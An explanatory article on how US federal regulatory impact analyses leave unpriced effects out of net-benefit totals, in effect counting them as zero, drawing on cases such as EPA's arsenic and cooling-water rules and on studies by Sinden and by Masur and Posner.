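# Unquantified effects treated as zero in regulatory analysis

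## What a regulatory cost-benefit analysis is and why some effects have no number

Before a US federal agency issues a major rule, such as a limit on a pollutant or a safety standard for trucks, it has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. The agency's analysts use cost-benefit analysis, in which they express as many effects as they can in dollars and subtract the total costs from the total benefits. The result is the rule's monetised net benefits.

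Agencies leave some effects of a rule out of the total in a cost-benefit analysis because they can't count or price them. An agency may know that a chemical harms the immune system but not how many people it makes ill, or it may know how many acres of wetland a rule would save but have no price for an acre. Critics say that such effects then count as zero, so harms that are hard to price have no influence on the decision.

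A quantified effect is one that the agency states in physical units, such as deaths avoided or tonnes emitted. A monetised effect also has a dollar figure, so the analyst can compare it with the costs. An unquantified effect is described only in words. The wetland is quantified but not monetised. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, treats quantifying and monetising as separate steps because an analyst can fail at either one.

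### Who requires the analysis

Ronald Reagan first required agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of their rules in 1981, and presidents of both parties have kept the requirement. Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, is the order now in force. Reagan had required a rule's benefits to outweigh its costs. Clinton asked instead for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, and he acknowledged in the order that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify. So, on paper, an agency may issue a rule whose benefits measured in dollars are less than its costs, if it can explain why.

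The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), checks the analysis. Agencies must do a full analysis only for larger rules. As of September 2026, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), these are rules that would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or would materially harm such things as jobs, the environment or public health. Joe Biden doubled the dollar threshold in 2023, arguing that inflation had eroded a figure from the 1970s, and Donald Trump undid the change in January 2025. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, write in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) that the reversal did not surprise them. They suspect that agencies do too little analysis and often do it badly.

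### From baseline to net benefits

The analyst begins with a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule, because every cost and benefit is measured against it. Choosing the baseline takes judgement. Robinson (2025), a past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, warned OMB in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that firms may comply early with a rule they expect, and that mixing those changes with the effects of the agency's decision can mislead readers.

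Comparing an agency's preferred rule only with doing nothing is a weak test. In Sinden's example, the best available rule would cut emissions of a pollutant from 100 tons to 25 and yield $15 billion in net benefits, but a much weaker rule that cut them only to 99 tons and yielded $1 billion would also pass. To find the better rule, the analyst has to put numbers on the costs and benefits at each of a range of stringency levels.

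For each option the analyst now works out the physical effects. For human health there is a routine with four stages, quantitative risk assessment:

- Hazard identification: do studies of people, or long-term experiments on animals, show that the pollutant causes the disease?
- Dose-response evaluation: how much disease follows from how much exposure? The studies mostly cover doses well above those that pollution produces, so the analyst has to extrapolate the curve downwards, and often from animals to people as well.
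- Exposure assessment: how many people breathe, drink or eat the pollutant, and how much of it?
- Risk characterisation: multiply the two previous results together.

If a workplace chemical raises each worker's lifetime chance of cancer by 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 workers handle it, analysts expect one extra case of cancer. They can estimate ecological harm in a similar way, but the procedure is much less settled.

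Next the analyst looks for prices. A bigger commercial fish catch is easy to value because fish have a market price. Most of what environmental rules protect has no market, so economists infer its value indirectly. They compare house prices beside open land with prices elsewhere, or add up what hikers spend to reach a national park. When such methods aren't possible, they survey people about what they would pay. One survey put the average Californian household's willingness to pay for a doubling of the gray whale population at $18.14 a year, and another put the value of avoiding a case of chronic bronchitis at $457,000. These numbers are contestable because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and economists have no agreed reason to prefer either measure. Since the surveys almost always ask about paying, they can be criticized for undervaluing what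 they measure.

Costs and benefits also fall in different years, so the analyst discounts future amounts to present values. A benefit of *B* dollars arriving in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the discount rate. The choice of rate greatly affects the value of preventing diseases that develop slowly. A $10 million benefit thirty years away is worth about $5.5 million today at 2 per cent, $4.1 million at 3 per cent and $1.3 million at 7 per cent.

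Net benefits are the present value of the monetised benefits minus the present value of the monetised costs. The agency sends the draft rule and its analysis to OIRA, which has had between forty and sixty staff since 1990 and has also reviewed rules from independent agencies since February 2025. Under Executive Order 12866, OIRA has 90 days for its review, or 45 if it has already seen largely the same material, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to OMB's October 2025 memo *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. In that memo, OIRA cut its limit to 28 days for actions that remove regulation and to 14 for some repeals, as The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) noted.

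### Turning deaths into money

For rules that save lives, the most important price is the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. The name misleads people because the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

Economists often infer the value of a statistical life from wages. They compare pay in jobs with a high risk of death with pay in safer ones to estimate how much workers give up to avoid the extra risk. In Sinden's illustration, the average person would forgo $10 in wages to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. A million such people would together forgo $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

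Suppose a pollution rule lowers the yearly risk of death by two in a million for 5 million people. It prevents 5,000,000 × 0.000002 = 10 deaths a year. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $100 million a year, and if the industry spends $80 million a year on compliance, monetised net benefits are $20 million a year. The calculation is impossible if any factor is missing. For example, toxicologists may be confident that the pollutant also damages kidneys, but if nobody has measured how the damage rises with the dose, analysts have no risk reduction to multiply by 5 million people, so they can only describe the kidney damage in words.

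### Circular A-4 and its revisions

In September 2003, OMB issued Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on the analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires (OMB 2023). In the 2003 text, OMB asks agencies to identify the market failure that justifies a rule, focus on effects on people in the United States, report foreign effects separately, and show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. OMB also warns that when important effects have no dollar value, the net benefits figure "does not provide a full evaluation" and can even mislead. For such cases it suggests break-even analysis, which means working out how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

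OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. It drew 4,492 comments, of which 185 were distinct and substantive, by a count that Robinson cites. The final version, published on 9 November, recommended a single default discount rate of 2 per cent, up from 1.7 per cent in the draft (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). It kept the draft's recommendations to take a global view of effects and to give more weight to gains and losses of poorer people. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the draft, worried in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that this weighting would combine efficiency and fairness in a single number. He also thought the 1.7 per cent rate was falsely precise. According to The Regulatory Review, the revisions generally made the case for regulation look stronger, and opponents of strict regulation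 disliked them.

The revision lasted little more than a year. Trump's order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. The order also requires agencies to name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it caps the total cost of new rules. The cap applies only to costs and excludes all benefits, whether or not they have a dollar value.

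The 2003 text doesn't seem to have been replaced since, and Cordes treated it as the version in use in February 2026. Oddly, OMB had revised a sister document on federal spending, Circular A-94, along similar lines in 2023, and that revision was still in effect when Robinson wrote in 2025. The October 2025 memo adds guidance for deregulatory rules without replacing the circular. The duty to analyze costs and benefits also remains. According to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), the Transportation Department adopted a procedure in April 2026 requiring its rules to have either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why none is warranted. Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) reported that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center were still arguing for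 an exemption from OIRA's requirement in November 2026.

### Why a figure is missing

Sinden groups the reasons an effect has no number by the stage at which the analysis stops, and later counted such effects in 45 analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Many effects have no number because information is missing at some stage of risk assessment. Scientists may not have established that a pollutant causes the harm. If they have, they may not know the dose-response relationship, or the agency may lack data on how many people are exposed. Even an effect that can be counted may have no dollar value. EPA acknowledged both kinds of gap in a 2009 proposal on marine diesel engines. It said there was often too little scientific research to estimate effects such as early deaths from carbon monoxide, and too little economic research to value effects that scientists could count. EPA also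 struggled for years to find an uncontroversial price for the damage to fish and other aquatic life addressed by its rules on power plants' cooling water.

Some people also object on principle to pricing certain things. They hold that these things are incommensurable with money, meaning that no dollar figure could express their worth even with unlimited data. The usual example is a human life, and others are the extinction of a species and the dignity of people in wheelchairs. One version of the argument is that willingness to pay measures what people want as consumers, while regulators should consider what they value as citizens. An agency that accepts this view will deliberately leave such effects unpriced.

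The agency may also have run out of money, time or staff. This reason can overlap with any of the others, since a large enough study would presumably answer many of the open questions about doses or prices. But studies take years, and Robinson complains that even a survey needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a process she thinks should be made much easier.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which reason applies. Robinson observes that many major analyses lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some have no quantitative estimate of benefits. She says the cause is unclear. Analysts may lack data or resources, or may not know best practice, and officials may worry that a full analysis would undermine a policy they prefer.

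Some figures become available only after the government has acted. Epidemiologists could measure how badly lead in exhaust harmed children only once EPA had begun phasing lead out of petrol, which in effect created a control group. Sinden argues that the phase-out might never have happened if EPA had needed a full monetised analysis first.

### Why benefits go missing more often than costs

Most of the effects without a number are benefits. When a rule makes a power station fit a scrubber to its chimney, the scrubber has a market price, but the fewer early deaths and healthier lakes that result do not. Robinson recommends counting the inputs a rule requires, such as labour and materials, as costs and the resulting changes in welfare as benefits. If analysts sort effects this way, the imbalance is almost built in, because people buy most of the inputs but few of the outcomes.

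Costs can be hard to estimate too. Sinden cites Adam Finkel, who argued in 2014 that regulatory economists had failed to keep pace with improvements in risk analysis and that they neglect the difficulties of estimating costs. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in a 2001 Supreme Court case on air quality that cost estimates are necessarily speculative because they include the cost of unknown future technologies. A cost figure can therefore be badly wrong, but the analyst can still enter it in the sum, whereas an unstudied illness has no figure to enter.

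Effects that favor deregulation can also lack a number. When an agency repeals a rule, the savings to industry become the benefits. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* reports that OIRA's October 2025 memo listed several "pro-deregulatory considerations" that agencies might be unable to quantify. Agencies may describe these in words, though OIRA told them not to avoid quantifying where they can. Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, doubts that the benefits OIRA claims for deregulation are unique to deregulation.

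### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001 EPA lowered the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The old limit was the baseline, and the options were various stricter limits. The costs were mostly for treatment. Water systems above the new limit had to remove arsenic or find another source, and engineers can estimate what either would cost.

Studies associate arsenic with seven kinds of cancer. In estimating the benefits, EPA put figures on only two, bladder and lung cancer. Sinden takes this count from a 2002 article by Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran OIRA. EPA also had no figures for many harms other than cancer, including effects on the lungs, heart and blood vessels, immune system, nerves and hormones.

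For the five cancers without figures, the most likely gaps are the evidence of cause and the dose-response curve. A lack of exposure data can hardly explain why two other cancers have figures, because the same people drink the same water whichever cancer they develop. Nor can the lack of a price explain it, at least for fatal cases, because a death from any cancer takes the same value of a statistical life. For the effects on immunity and hormones, economists would also have needed a separate price for every nonfatal illness, even with a good dose-response curve for each effect.

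## How a missing number comes to count as zero

EPA did not claim that the five cancers it left out of its arsenic estimate were harmless. But its dollar total came out exactly as it would have if arsenic did not cause them. Critics of cost-benefit analysis think this happens routinely and makes regulation too weak. Their argument rests on three claims:

- Some effects of a rule have no dollar figure.
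- An effect with no figure adds nothing to the sum, so the sum comes out as if the effect were worth zero.
- Officials choose between rules by looking at the sum.

The argument fails if analysts can price nearly everything that matters, if officials pay little attention to the sum, or if analysts mark the gap so that nobody overlooks it, as EPA sometimes does by writing "+B" after its total. Few people deny that figures go missing, and the step from a blank to a zero is mostly arithmetic. People disagree much more about whether officials follow the sum.

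### Tribe's palm print

The worry is older than Reagan's executive order. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe 1971) raised it about trials, at a time when some lawyers wanted jurors to weigh evidence using probability theory. Tribe thought that people with a powerful mathematical tool are tempted to use it on whatever is easiest to count, a habit he summed up as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist."

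His main example came from an article by Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a teacher of statistics. Someone has killed a woman with a knife, and there is a palm print on it that looks like her boyfriend's. Only one person in a thousand has such a print. Suppose a juror thought, before hearing about the print, that there was a 25 per cent chance that the boyfriend did it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the new probability:

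P(*X* given *E*) = P(*E* given *X*) × P(*X*) / (P(*E* given *X*) × P(*X*) + P(*E* given not-*X*) × P(not-*X*))

*X* means that the boyfriend used the knife to kill her, and *E* means that a print like his is on it. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave a print, so P(*E* given *X*) is 1. They also assumed that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence, so P(*E* given not-*X*) is 0.001. P(*X* given *E*) is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.00075), or 0.997.

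Tribe pointed out that a murderer may wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that somebody may have planted the boyfriend's knife to frame him. Nobody knows how likely either is, and by leaving them out Finkelstein and Fairley had in effect set both probabilities to zero. Tribe tried 0.1 for each. The probability of finding a matching print then falls to 0.9 if the boyfriend did it and rises to about 0.101 if he didn't, and the probability that he did it drops from 0.997 to 0.75. With a more common print and a higher risk of framing, the correction lowered the probability from 0.769 to 0.469, which is enough to change who wins a civil case. Tribe's 0.1 was only a guess, but zero is a worse guess because nobody thinks framing is impossible.

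The problem had already come up in court in 1968, when the California Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction. The prosecutor had told jurors there was one chance in twelve million that the couple on trial were innocent. One of the court's four objections was that jurors could not put a number on the risk that the witnesses were mistaken or lying, so they would have to leave it out of any calculation and would be tempted to give the prosecutor's figure too much weight.

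Tribe drew a stronger conclusion, that quantifying some important factors but not others may cause more mistakes than using no numbers at all. He supported this with reasoning and worked cases but did not test it on jurors, and the experiments on how numbers affect judgement are separate evidence. He also limited his argument in two ways that matter for regulation. He conceded that a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the temptation, which describes EPA much better than a jury. And he agreed with Howard Raiffa, a professor who had read the argument, that mathematics was useful for showing where the distortion came from and how big it was, but he objected to its formal use at trial.

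### What a price leaves out

*Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman 2002) attacks the use of cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy. It notes that an analyst needs a price for every relevant effect, but that economists have estimated artificial prices for "many, though by no means all" of the benefits of regulation. Most of its criticism, however, is of the prices that do exist. It lists four flaws, none of which is missing prices: implausible valuation methods, discounting that trivializes future harms, money totals that leave out fairness and morality, and a process that is neither objective nor transparent.

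Even when an effect has a price, part of it can be counted as zero. Heinzerling and Ackerman describe an example in the value of a statistical life, which was $6.3 million when they wrote. That figure comes from what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, and it leaves out their concern for the lives of others. Economists do ask how much a wilderness is worth to people who will never visit it, but Heinzerling and Ackerman knew of no attempt to ask the same question about the life of a stranger. An analyst may therefore value an avoided death at $6.3 million and still count other people's concern about that death as zero.

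They make a similar point about consent. A day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water at the old arsenic limit carry roughly the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. Most people think the government has more reason to act on the water, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic. An analyst who multiplies each risk by the same value of a statistical life gets roughly the same figure for all three, whether or not people consented to the risk.

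Heinzerling and Ackerman also complain that analysts value reductions in risk but ignore the deaths avoided. This complaint is less convincing because paying to reduce a risk of death is already a way of valuing the deaths, and a second figure might count them twice.

### The arithmetic

Let *B* be the value of the benefits that have been given a dollar figure, *U* the value of the benefits that have not, and *C* the costs, and assume for now that the costs are complete. The true net benefit of a rule is *B* + *U* − *C*, but the agency reports *B* − *C*. The reported figure is correct only if *U* is zero, so leaving *U* out treats it as zero even if nobody believes it is.

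Suppose an agency is choosing between three versions of a rule. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Version | Cost (*C*) | Priced benefit (*B*) | Unpriced benefit (*U*) | Reported net benefit (*B* − *C*) | True net benefit (*B* + *U* − *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 120 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Middle | 180 | 190 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Strict | 320 | 260 | 130 | −60 | 70 |

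The strict version is the best and the lenient one the worst, but an official who sees only the reported figures will choose the lenient version and think the strict one does more harm than good. Moving from lenient to middle costs 80 more and adds 70 in priced benefits, so it looks like a loss of 10, but it also adds 35 in unpriced benefits. Moving from middle to strict looks like a loss of 70 but adds 85 in unpriced benefits.

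The ranking reverses because *U* grows quickly as the rule gets stricter. Such growth is plausible for some harms. If every extra ton of pollution removed saves more wildlife, and nobody can price wildlife, the sum may leave out most of what the strict version achieves. Fast growth is less plausible if the first cuts in pollution save nearly all the wildlife that any rule could save.

Leaving out *U* sometimes does no harm. If the unpriced benefits were 2, 6 and 15, the true figures would be 22, 16 and −45, and the lenient version would still be the best. Whether an omission changes the choice depends on its size relative to the gaps between the options. The lenient and middle versions are only 10 apart in the reported column, so the middle version overtakes the lenient one if its unpriced benefits are more than 10 higher.

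Omitting *U* also leaves the ranking unchanged if *U* is the same for every option. With unpriced benefits of 70 each, the true figures are 90, 80 and 10, in the same order as the reported ones. But the strict version now shows a gain of 10 instead of a loss of 60. The agency would be right to prefer the lenient version, but it would be wrong to think the strict one was worse than no rule, which brings none of the unpriced benefit.

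### Passing a rule and choosing how strict to make it

This is why it matters how the agency uses the analysis. Sinden distinguishes using it as a "litmus test", to check whether one proposed rule is better than doing nothing, from using it to set the standard by comparing many levels of strictness.

In a litmus test, leaving out benefits can make a rule wrongly fail but can't make it wrongly pass. If the priced benefits already exceed the full costs, adding more benefits can't change the result. When EPA revised its standard for particle pollution in the late 1990s, it estimated benefits of $58 billion to $110 billion against costs of $6 billion, so the standard passed without a price for the remaining benefits.

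If the priced benefits are less than the costs, the result may be inconclusive. *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sinden 2014) gives the example of a rule that costs $200 million and has some unknown benefits. With $250 million in priced benefits, the rule passes. With $150 million, an analyst can't tell whether benefits exceed costs, but could probably still say that the costs are not "wholly disproportionate", a looser test that EPA has used under the Clean Water Act. With $500,000, the unknown benefits would have to be about 400 times the priced ones for total benefits to match the costs, and an analyst may not be able to reach a conclusion under either test.

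The reason the price is missing also matters. If EPA knows that a rule will keep 50 pounds of phosphorus out of a river, it can at least ask whether that is worth $100. Sinden contrasts this with dioxin, which causes cancer. EPA might be able to estimate how many cancers a limit on dioxin would prevent, but researchers suspect that dioxin also disrupts hormones, and they know very little about its effects on ecosystems. Officials can't weigh an effect, even roughly, if nobody knows what it is. Break-even analysis doesn't help much either, because someone has to judge whether the missing benefits are likely to be big enough to justify the rule.

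The problem is worse when an agency is deciding how strict to make a standard. A stricter version is worth choosing if its extra benefits, priced and unpriced together, exceed its extra cost. An agency that counts only priced benefits will set too weak a standard whenever a stricter one would also bring unpriced benefits. If the next increase in strictness costs ten times as much as the last, the omitted benefits will hardly change where the agency should stop, but if costs rise gently, a small omission can lead to a much weaker rule.

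A rule can easily pass a cost-benefit test and still be too weak. EPA estimated that the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on greenhouse gases from power stations, would bring net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030. It had no figures for several other benefits, including less illness from ozone and less damage from acid rain. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, observe that a full count might have justified an even stronger rule. But the best level of strictness might also have been the same, since it depends on how costs would have risen under a stricter rule, which can't be determined from the net benefit of the chosen one.

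### False formality

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin described how he made hard decisions. He listed the reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then judged their weights without claiming "the precision of algebraic quantities". Sinden places this method at one end of a spectrum and full economic analysis at the other. In a full economic analysis, the analyst puts a monetary value on every effect at every level of strictness and finds the level at which the cost of going one step further equals the benefit.

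Informal weighing and complete pricing can both be reasonable. Franklin could give heavy weight to a reason he had no number for, and an economist who had priced everything would leave nothing out. An agency goes wrong when it prices only some effects and then compares the totals as if it had priced them all. Sinden called this "failed formalism" in her 2014 draft and "false formality" in the published version, *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015).

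Her main example is EPA's rule on cooling water. Power stations draw in billions of gallons a day from rivers, lakes and estuaries, killing billions of fish and other organisms on the screens and in the machinery. In 2001 EPA based its standard for new plants on what the industry could afford. It required closed-cycle cooling, which recirculates the water, after finding that this would cost less than 1 per cent of revenues at all but nine of the affected plants. EPA did not try to put a dollar value on the fish, and OIRA accepted the analysis.

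For existing plants, EPA sent OIRA a draft that would have required closed-cycle cooling only at the 59 largest and most damaging. This time EPA did try to price the benefits, although it warned in the draft that it could not make a complete comparison. It had no data on whole groups of organisms, including shrimp, crabs and endangered sea turtles. Of the fish it did include, it counted fewer than 2 per cent, the ones people would probably have caught. After OIRA's review, the requirement was gone. The only reason EPA gave was that the costs of $413 million outweighed the benefits of $146 million.

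The missing benefits had to exceed $267 million to reverse that result. In comments on the proposal, Ackerman estimated that correcting a few of the errors would multiply the benefits by four to six, to between $584 million and $876 million. EPA later surveyed households for a new version of the rule. From the early results, Ackerman, whom environmental groups had hired, calculated benefits of $1.3 billion to $7 billion a year. Industry groups called the survey deeply flawed, and people do tend to overstate what they would pay. Nobody knows what the fish were worth, but a method that gave more than 98 per cent of them no value is hard to defend.

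The same error grows when people add up many rules. Suppose the three versions in the table were three separate rules. The reported total would be a loss of 30, with one of the three rules seeming to fail, when the true total would be a gain of 155 and all three would pass. Anyone who adds up a year's net benefits, or counts how many rules fail, treats every blank as zero, and readers of the total can no longer see the agency's description of what was missing.

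Tables of cost per year of life saved also treat any other benefit a standard might have, such as preventing a nonfatal illness, as zero. Heinzerling and Ackerman reproduce one in which a chloroform standard at 48 pulp mills costs $99 billion per year of life saved. Critics of regulation have used such tables to argue that the government wastes money and lives, though according to Heinzerling and Ackerman, the government had never proposed any of the measures in the table they reproduce.

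### Does the sum decide?

All three claims seem to have held for the cooling-water rule, but the evidence for the third is indirect. Sinden infers from EPA's published reason that the sum drove the decision, and thinks OIRA may have pressed for it. But an agency may publish a reason that sounds better than the real one. If OIRA already wanted a cheaper rule, the incomplete sum gave it a respectable argument but may not have changed the outcome.

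In *The Shaky Legal and Policy Foundations of Cost-Benefit Orthodoxy in Environmental Law*, Sinden writes that cost-benefit analysis has been "largely ineffectual and irrelevant" in the actual writing of environmental rules, and that even its strongest supporters have wondered whether it affects agencies' decisions. In most environmental statutes, Congress told agencies to set standards by other criteria, such as feasibility or the protection of public health. EPA went ahead with water quality standards for Florida in 2010 even though the benefits it had priced were lower than the costs.

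Critics therefore can't easily claim both that cost-benefit analysis is irrelevant and that its missing numbers do great damage. They can make the narrower claim that the analysis matters in some decisions, perhaps because OIRA uses it against rules it dislikes, but they would need evidence from particular decisions to support this.

### Leaving the unpriceable out on purpose

The legal scholar Arden Rowell thinks analysts should leave some effects out of the sum. In a 2012 article that Sinden quotes, she writes that benefits incommensurable with money are not "worthless", but that they should not affect the outcome of a monetary analysis, because such an analysis deals in money. She doesn't think cost-benefit analysis should be the only basis for policy, and agencies may still consider these benefits separately.

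Rowell accepts that a blank adds nothing to the sum and denies that this is a mistake. Her position has the advantage that everyone can see what the dollar figure means. If an analyst adjusts the figure for dignity or for an extinct species, readers can't tell how much of it is money and how much is the analyst's sympathy. But her approach works only if officials weigh the other benefits afterwards, and the cooling-water rule suggests that they may consider only the figure.

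The argument also covers few real cases. In the 45 analyses she reviewed, Sinden found no case where EPA left out a benefit because it was incommensurable with money. EPA cited missing data, missing methods or a lack of time and resources. Even on Rowell's view, a benefit that EPA would have priced with better data belongs in the calculation, so counting it as zero is a bad estimate.

### The opposite mistake

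Masur and Posner, law professors at Chicago, agree that agencies should not set missing benefits at zero. But they warn that missing numbers can also lead agencies to issue rules that are not worth their cost. In the table, the strict version has a reported loss of 60 but is worth issuing because its unpriced benefits are 130. If those benefits were only 15, the rule would have a net loss of 45. An agency could say "the unquantified benefits are substantial" in both cases, and readers could not tell them apart.

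Masur and Posner give examples of rules that agencies issued without estimating their total benefits. The Department of Agriculture estimated that its 2012 standards for school meals would cost $3.189 billion, but gave no figure for the benefits because it couldn't estimate the effect on obesity and other health problems. The Justice Department estimated that its rules to prevent prison rape would cost $468.5 million a year. It had a dollar value for each rape avoided but no estimate of how many the rules would prevent. With the missing benefits counted as zero, both rules would be heavy net losses. Both departments issued them anyway, so these officials clearly did not treat the missing benefits as zero. The analyses couldn't show whether the rules were good or bad.

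Masur and Posner found that agencies sometimes fail to price costs as well. If *U* is the unpriced benefit and *V* the unpriced cost, the reported figure is wrong by *U* − *V*. A rule whose unpriced costs exceed its unpriced benefits looks better than it is, so the error does not always favor weak regulation.

They suspect that agencies have a motive to leave benefits blank. Officials would be embarrassed to issue a rule that failed a cost-benefit test by their own figures, and a low estimate would invite a challenge in court, so they are tempted to say that a benefit can't be quantified. Sinden suspects the opposite, that agencies quantify more than their data allow in order to seem credible to OIRA and the public. The cooling-water rule fits her account, and the school meals example fits theirs. Neither side has shown which motive is more common, and both could operate in different agencies.

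The deeper disagreement is about whether officials can weigh something without putting a number on it. Some scholars say they can, but Masur and Posner reply, "we do not understand what that could mean." They have a point, because any choice implies a number. An agency that issues the strict version in the table is acting as if the unpriced benefits are worth at least 60, and one that rejects it because the sum is negative is acting as if they are worth less. Masur and Posner want agencies to state the figure, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more.

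## How often important effects go without a number

Several researchers have read large batches of regulatory impact analyses and counted how often agencies left important effects without a dollar value. They all found that such gaps are common, but a count of gaps doesn't show how large the missing effects are.

### EPA's analyses from 2002 to 2015

Sinden made the most detailed count. She chose EPA because it has a reputation for doing cost-benefit analysis better than other agencies, and started with 52 analyses of major EPA rules that OIRA finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015. She dropped the analyses of two rules issued jointly with other agencies, one rule that EPA never finalised, and four that loosened regulation, because in those four the lost health benefits appear as costs. Of the 45 analyses that remained, 33 were for rules under the Clean Air Act.

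She couldn't measure benefits that EPA hadn't measured, so she recorded how EPA described them. She looked for cases where the agency called the benefits it had left out "important", "significant" or "substantial", or used equivalent words.

She found such language in 36 of the 45 analyses, or 80 per cent. EPA made the statement without qualification in 27 and hedged it with words like "potentially" in nine. In three of the 45, EPA did not put a dollar value on any benefits. It never claimed that its total included every significant benefit, and it added "+B" to the total in only 13 cases.

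In the other nine analyses EPA didn't describe the missing benefits in these terms, but it still left out a lot. For a 2010 rule on renovating homes with lead paint, it put a dollar value on the earnings that children under six would lose through lower IQ and on adults' medical costs for heart disease, but not on lead's other health effects. It also left out children who spend time in a friend's or relative's renovated house, saying it had covered the groups "for which calculations can be readily made".

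EPA's use of words like "significant" is weak evidence of how large an unquantified effect is. Its staff may write the word out of habit, and an agency defending an expensive rule has a reason to describe the missing benefits as large. The lead paint rule suggests that EPA can also omit the word when it would be justified. Sinden's 80 per cent therefore measures how often EPA said it had left out something that mattered or might matter.

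EPA often gave only a general reason for a gap, such as "methodology and data limitations". The most common specific reason was a lack of time, money or other resources, which EPA cited in over two-thirds of the analyses. It cited problems with each stage of risk assessment in roughly a third to a half, and a lack of data or models for putting a dollar value on effects in just over a third. If these explanations are honest, a bigger research budget would fill many of the gaps.

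Ecological benefits were the hardest for EPA to quantify. It gave a figure for any of them in only seven analyses, six of which were for water rules, and those figures were incomplete. In 35 other analyses it discussed ecological benefits only in words, and in three it didn't mention them.

### Fine particles and air toxics

EPA has well-established methods for putting a dollar value on the harm from one kind of air pollution, fine particles under 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), which cause early deaths. In 15 of the 33 Clean Air Act analyses, EPA priced only the benefits of reducing these particles, although all 15 rules would also have reduced other harmful pollutants. Only two of those rules were aimed at particles. In four more analyses, particles made up at least 99 per cent of the priced benefits.

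Air toxics are chemicals such as benzene, formaldehyde and arsenic, many of which are known or probable causes of cancer. EPA issued 15 rules aimed specifically at them, and in 13 it put no dollar value on the benefits of reducing them. In three of those 13, it put no dollar value on any benefit. In the other ten, the benefits it did value came mostly or entirely from reducing particle pollution, which equipment that controls toxic emissions also tends to cut. Economists call this kind of gain a co-benefit.

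The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same problem in a smaller sample of seven EPA analyses. It reported in 2014 that EPA had repeatedly not put a dollar value on benefits related to a rule's primary purpose. EPA attributed this to limited data, modelling, time and resources.

The co-benefits let EPA show that these rules were worth their cost without knowing what most of the toxics do to people. But a rule justified this way depends on a single set of dollar values, those for PM2.5, which EPA withdrew in 2026.

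### When the gaps could change the answer

For 30 of Sinden's 45 rules, the monetized benefits exceeded the costs, so leaving out other benefits couldn't have made the rule fail a cost-benefit test. For the other 15, the monetized benefits fell short of the costs, or might have, because the two ranges overlapped. In 12 of those 15, the shortfall was more than half of the total cost in at least part of the range.

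For eight of the 15 rules, EPA had described the missing benefits as important, significant or substantial. Leaving those benefits out of the totals could have made a good rule look bad. EPA did a break-even analysis for only three of the eight, one on oil and gas production and two on cooling water at power stations. For the other five, readers had only a verbal description of the missing benefits to weigh against a dollar shortfall.

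Eight in 45 is the better figure for how often the missing benefits could have changed a pass-or-fail result. The 80 per cent figure matters more for choosing how strict to make a rule. But in 18 of the 45 analyses, EPA estimated costs and benefits only for the rule it issued, and in another 14 it looked at two or three options. So in most cases EPA couldn't have used its figures to find the best level of strictness, even if it had put a monetary value on every benefit.

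### Across the government

Masur and Posner looked at more agencies over a shorter period. They collected all 106 major rules they found that 14 federal agencies had issued from 2010 to 2013, and sorted them by which effects had figures.

| What the agency put figures on | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and all benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
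| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Agencies had no benefit figure for 47 rules, of which 36 had only a cost figure and 11 had neither. Sinden reports both 36 and 47, depending on whether she includes the 11. Agencies had no cost figure for 20 rules and left out some of the costs in 28 of the 48 rules with partial figures. Masur and Posner thought most of the missing costs were small, such as the expense of administering a new scheme.

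Two details make these numbers less alarming. In 44 of the 48 rules with partial figures, the priced benefits already exceeded the priced costs. And the 36 rules with dollar figures for costs but not benefits were relatively cheap, averaging about $150 million each, excluding four rules that saved money, compared with about $750 million for the 48. The two most expensive of the 36 implemented parts of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The Department of Health and Human Services said it couldn't separate the benefits of one of them from those of the whole law.

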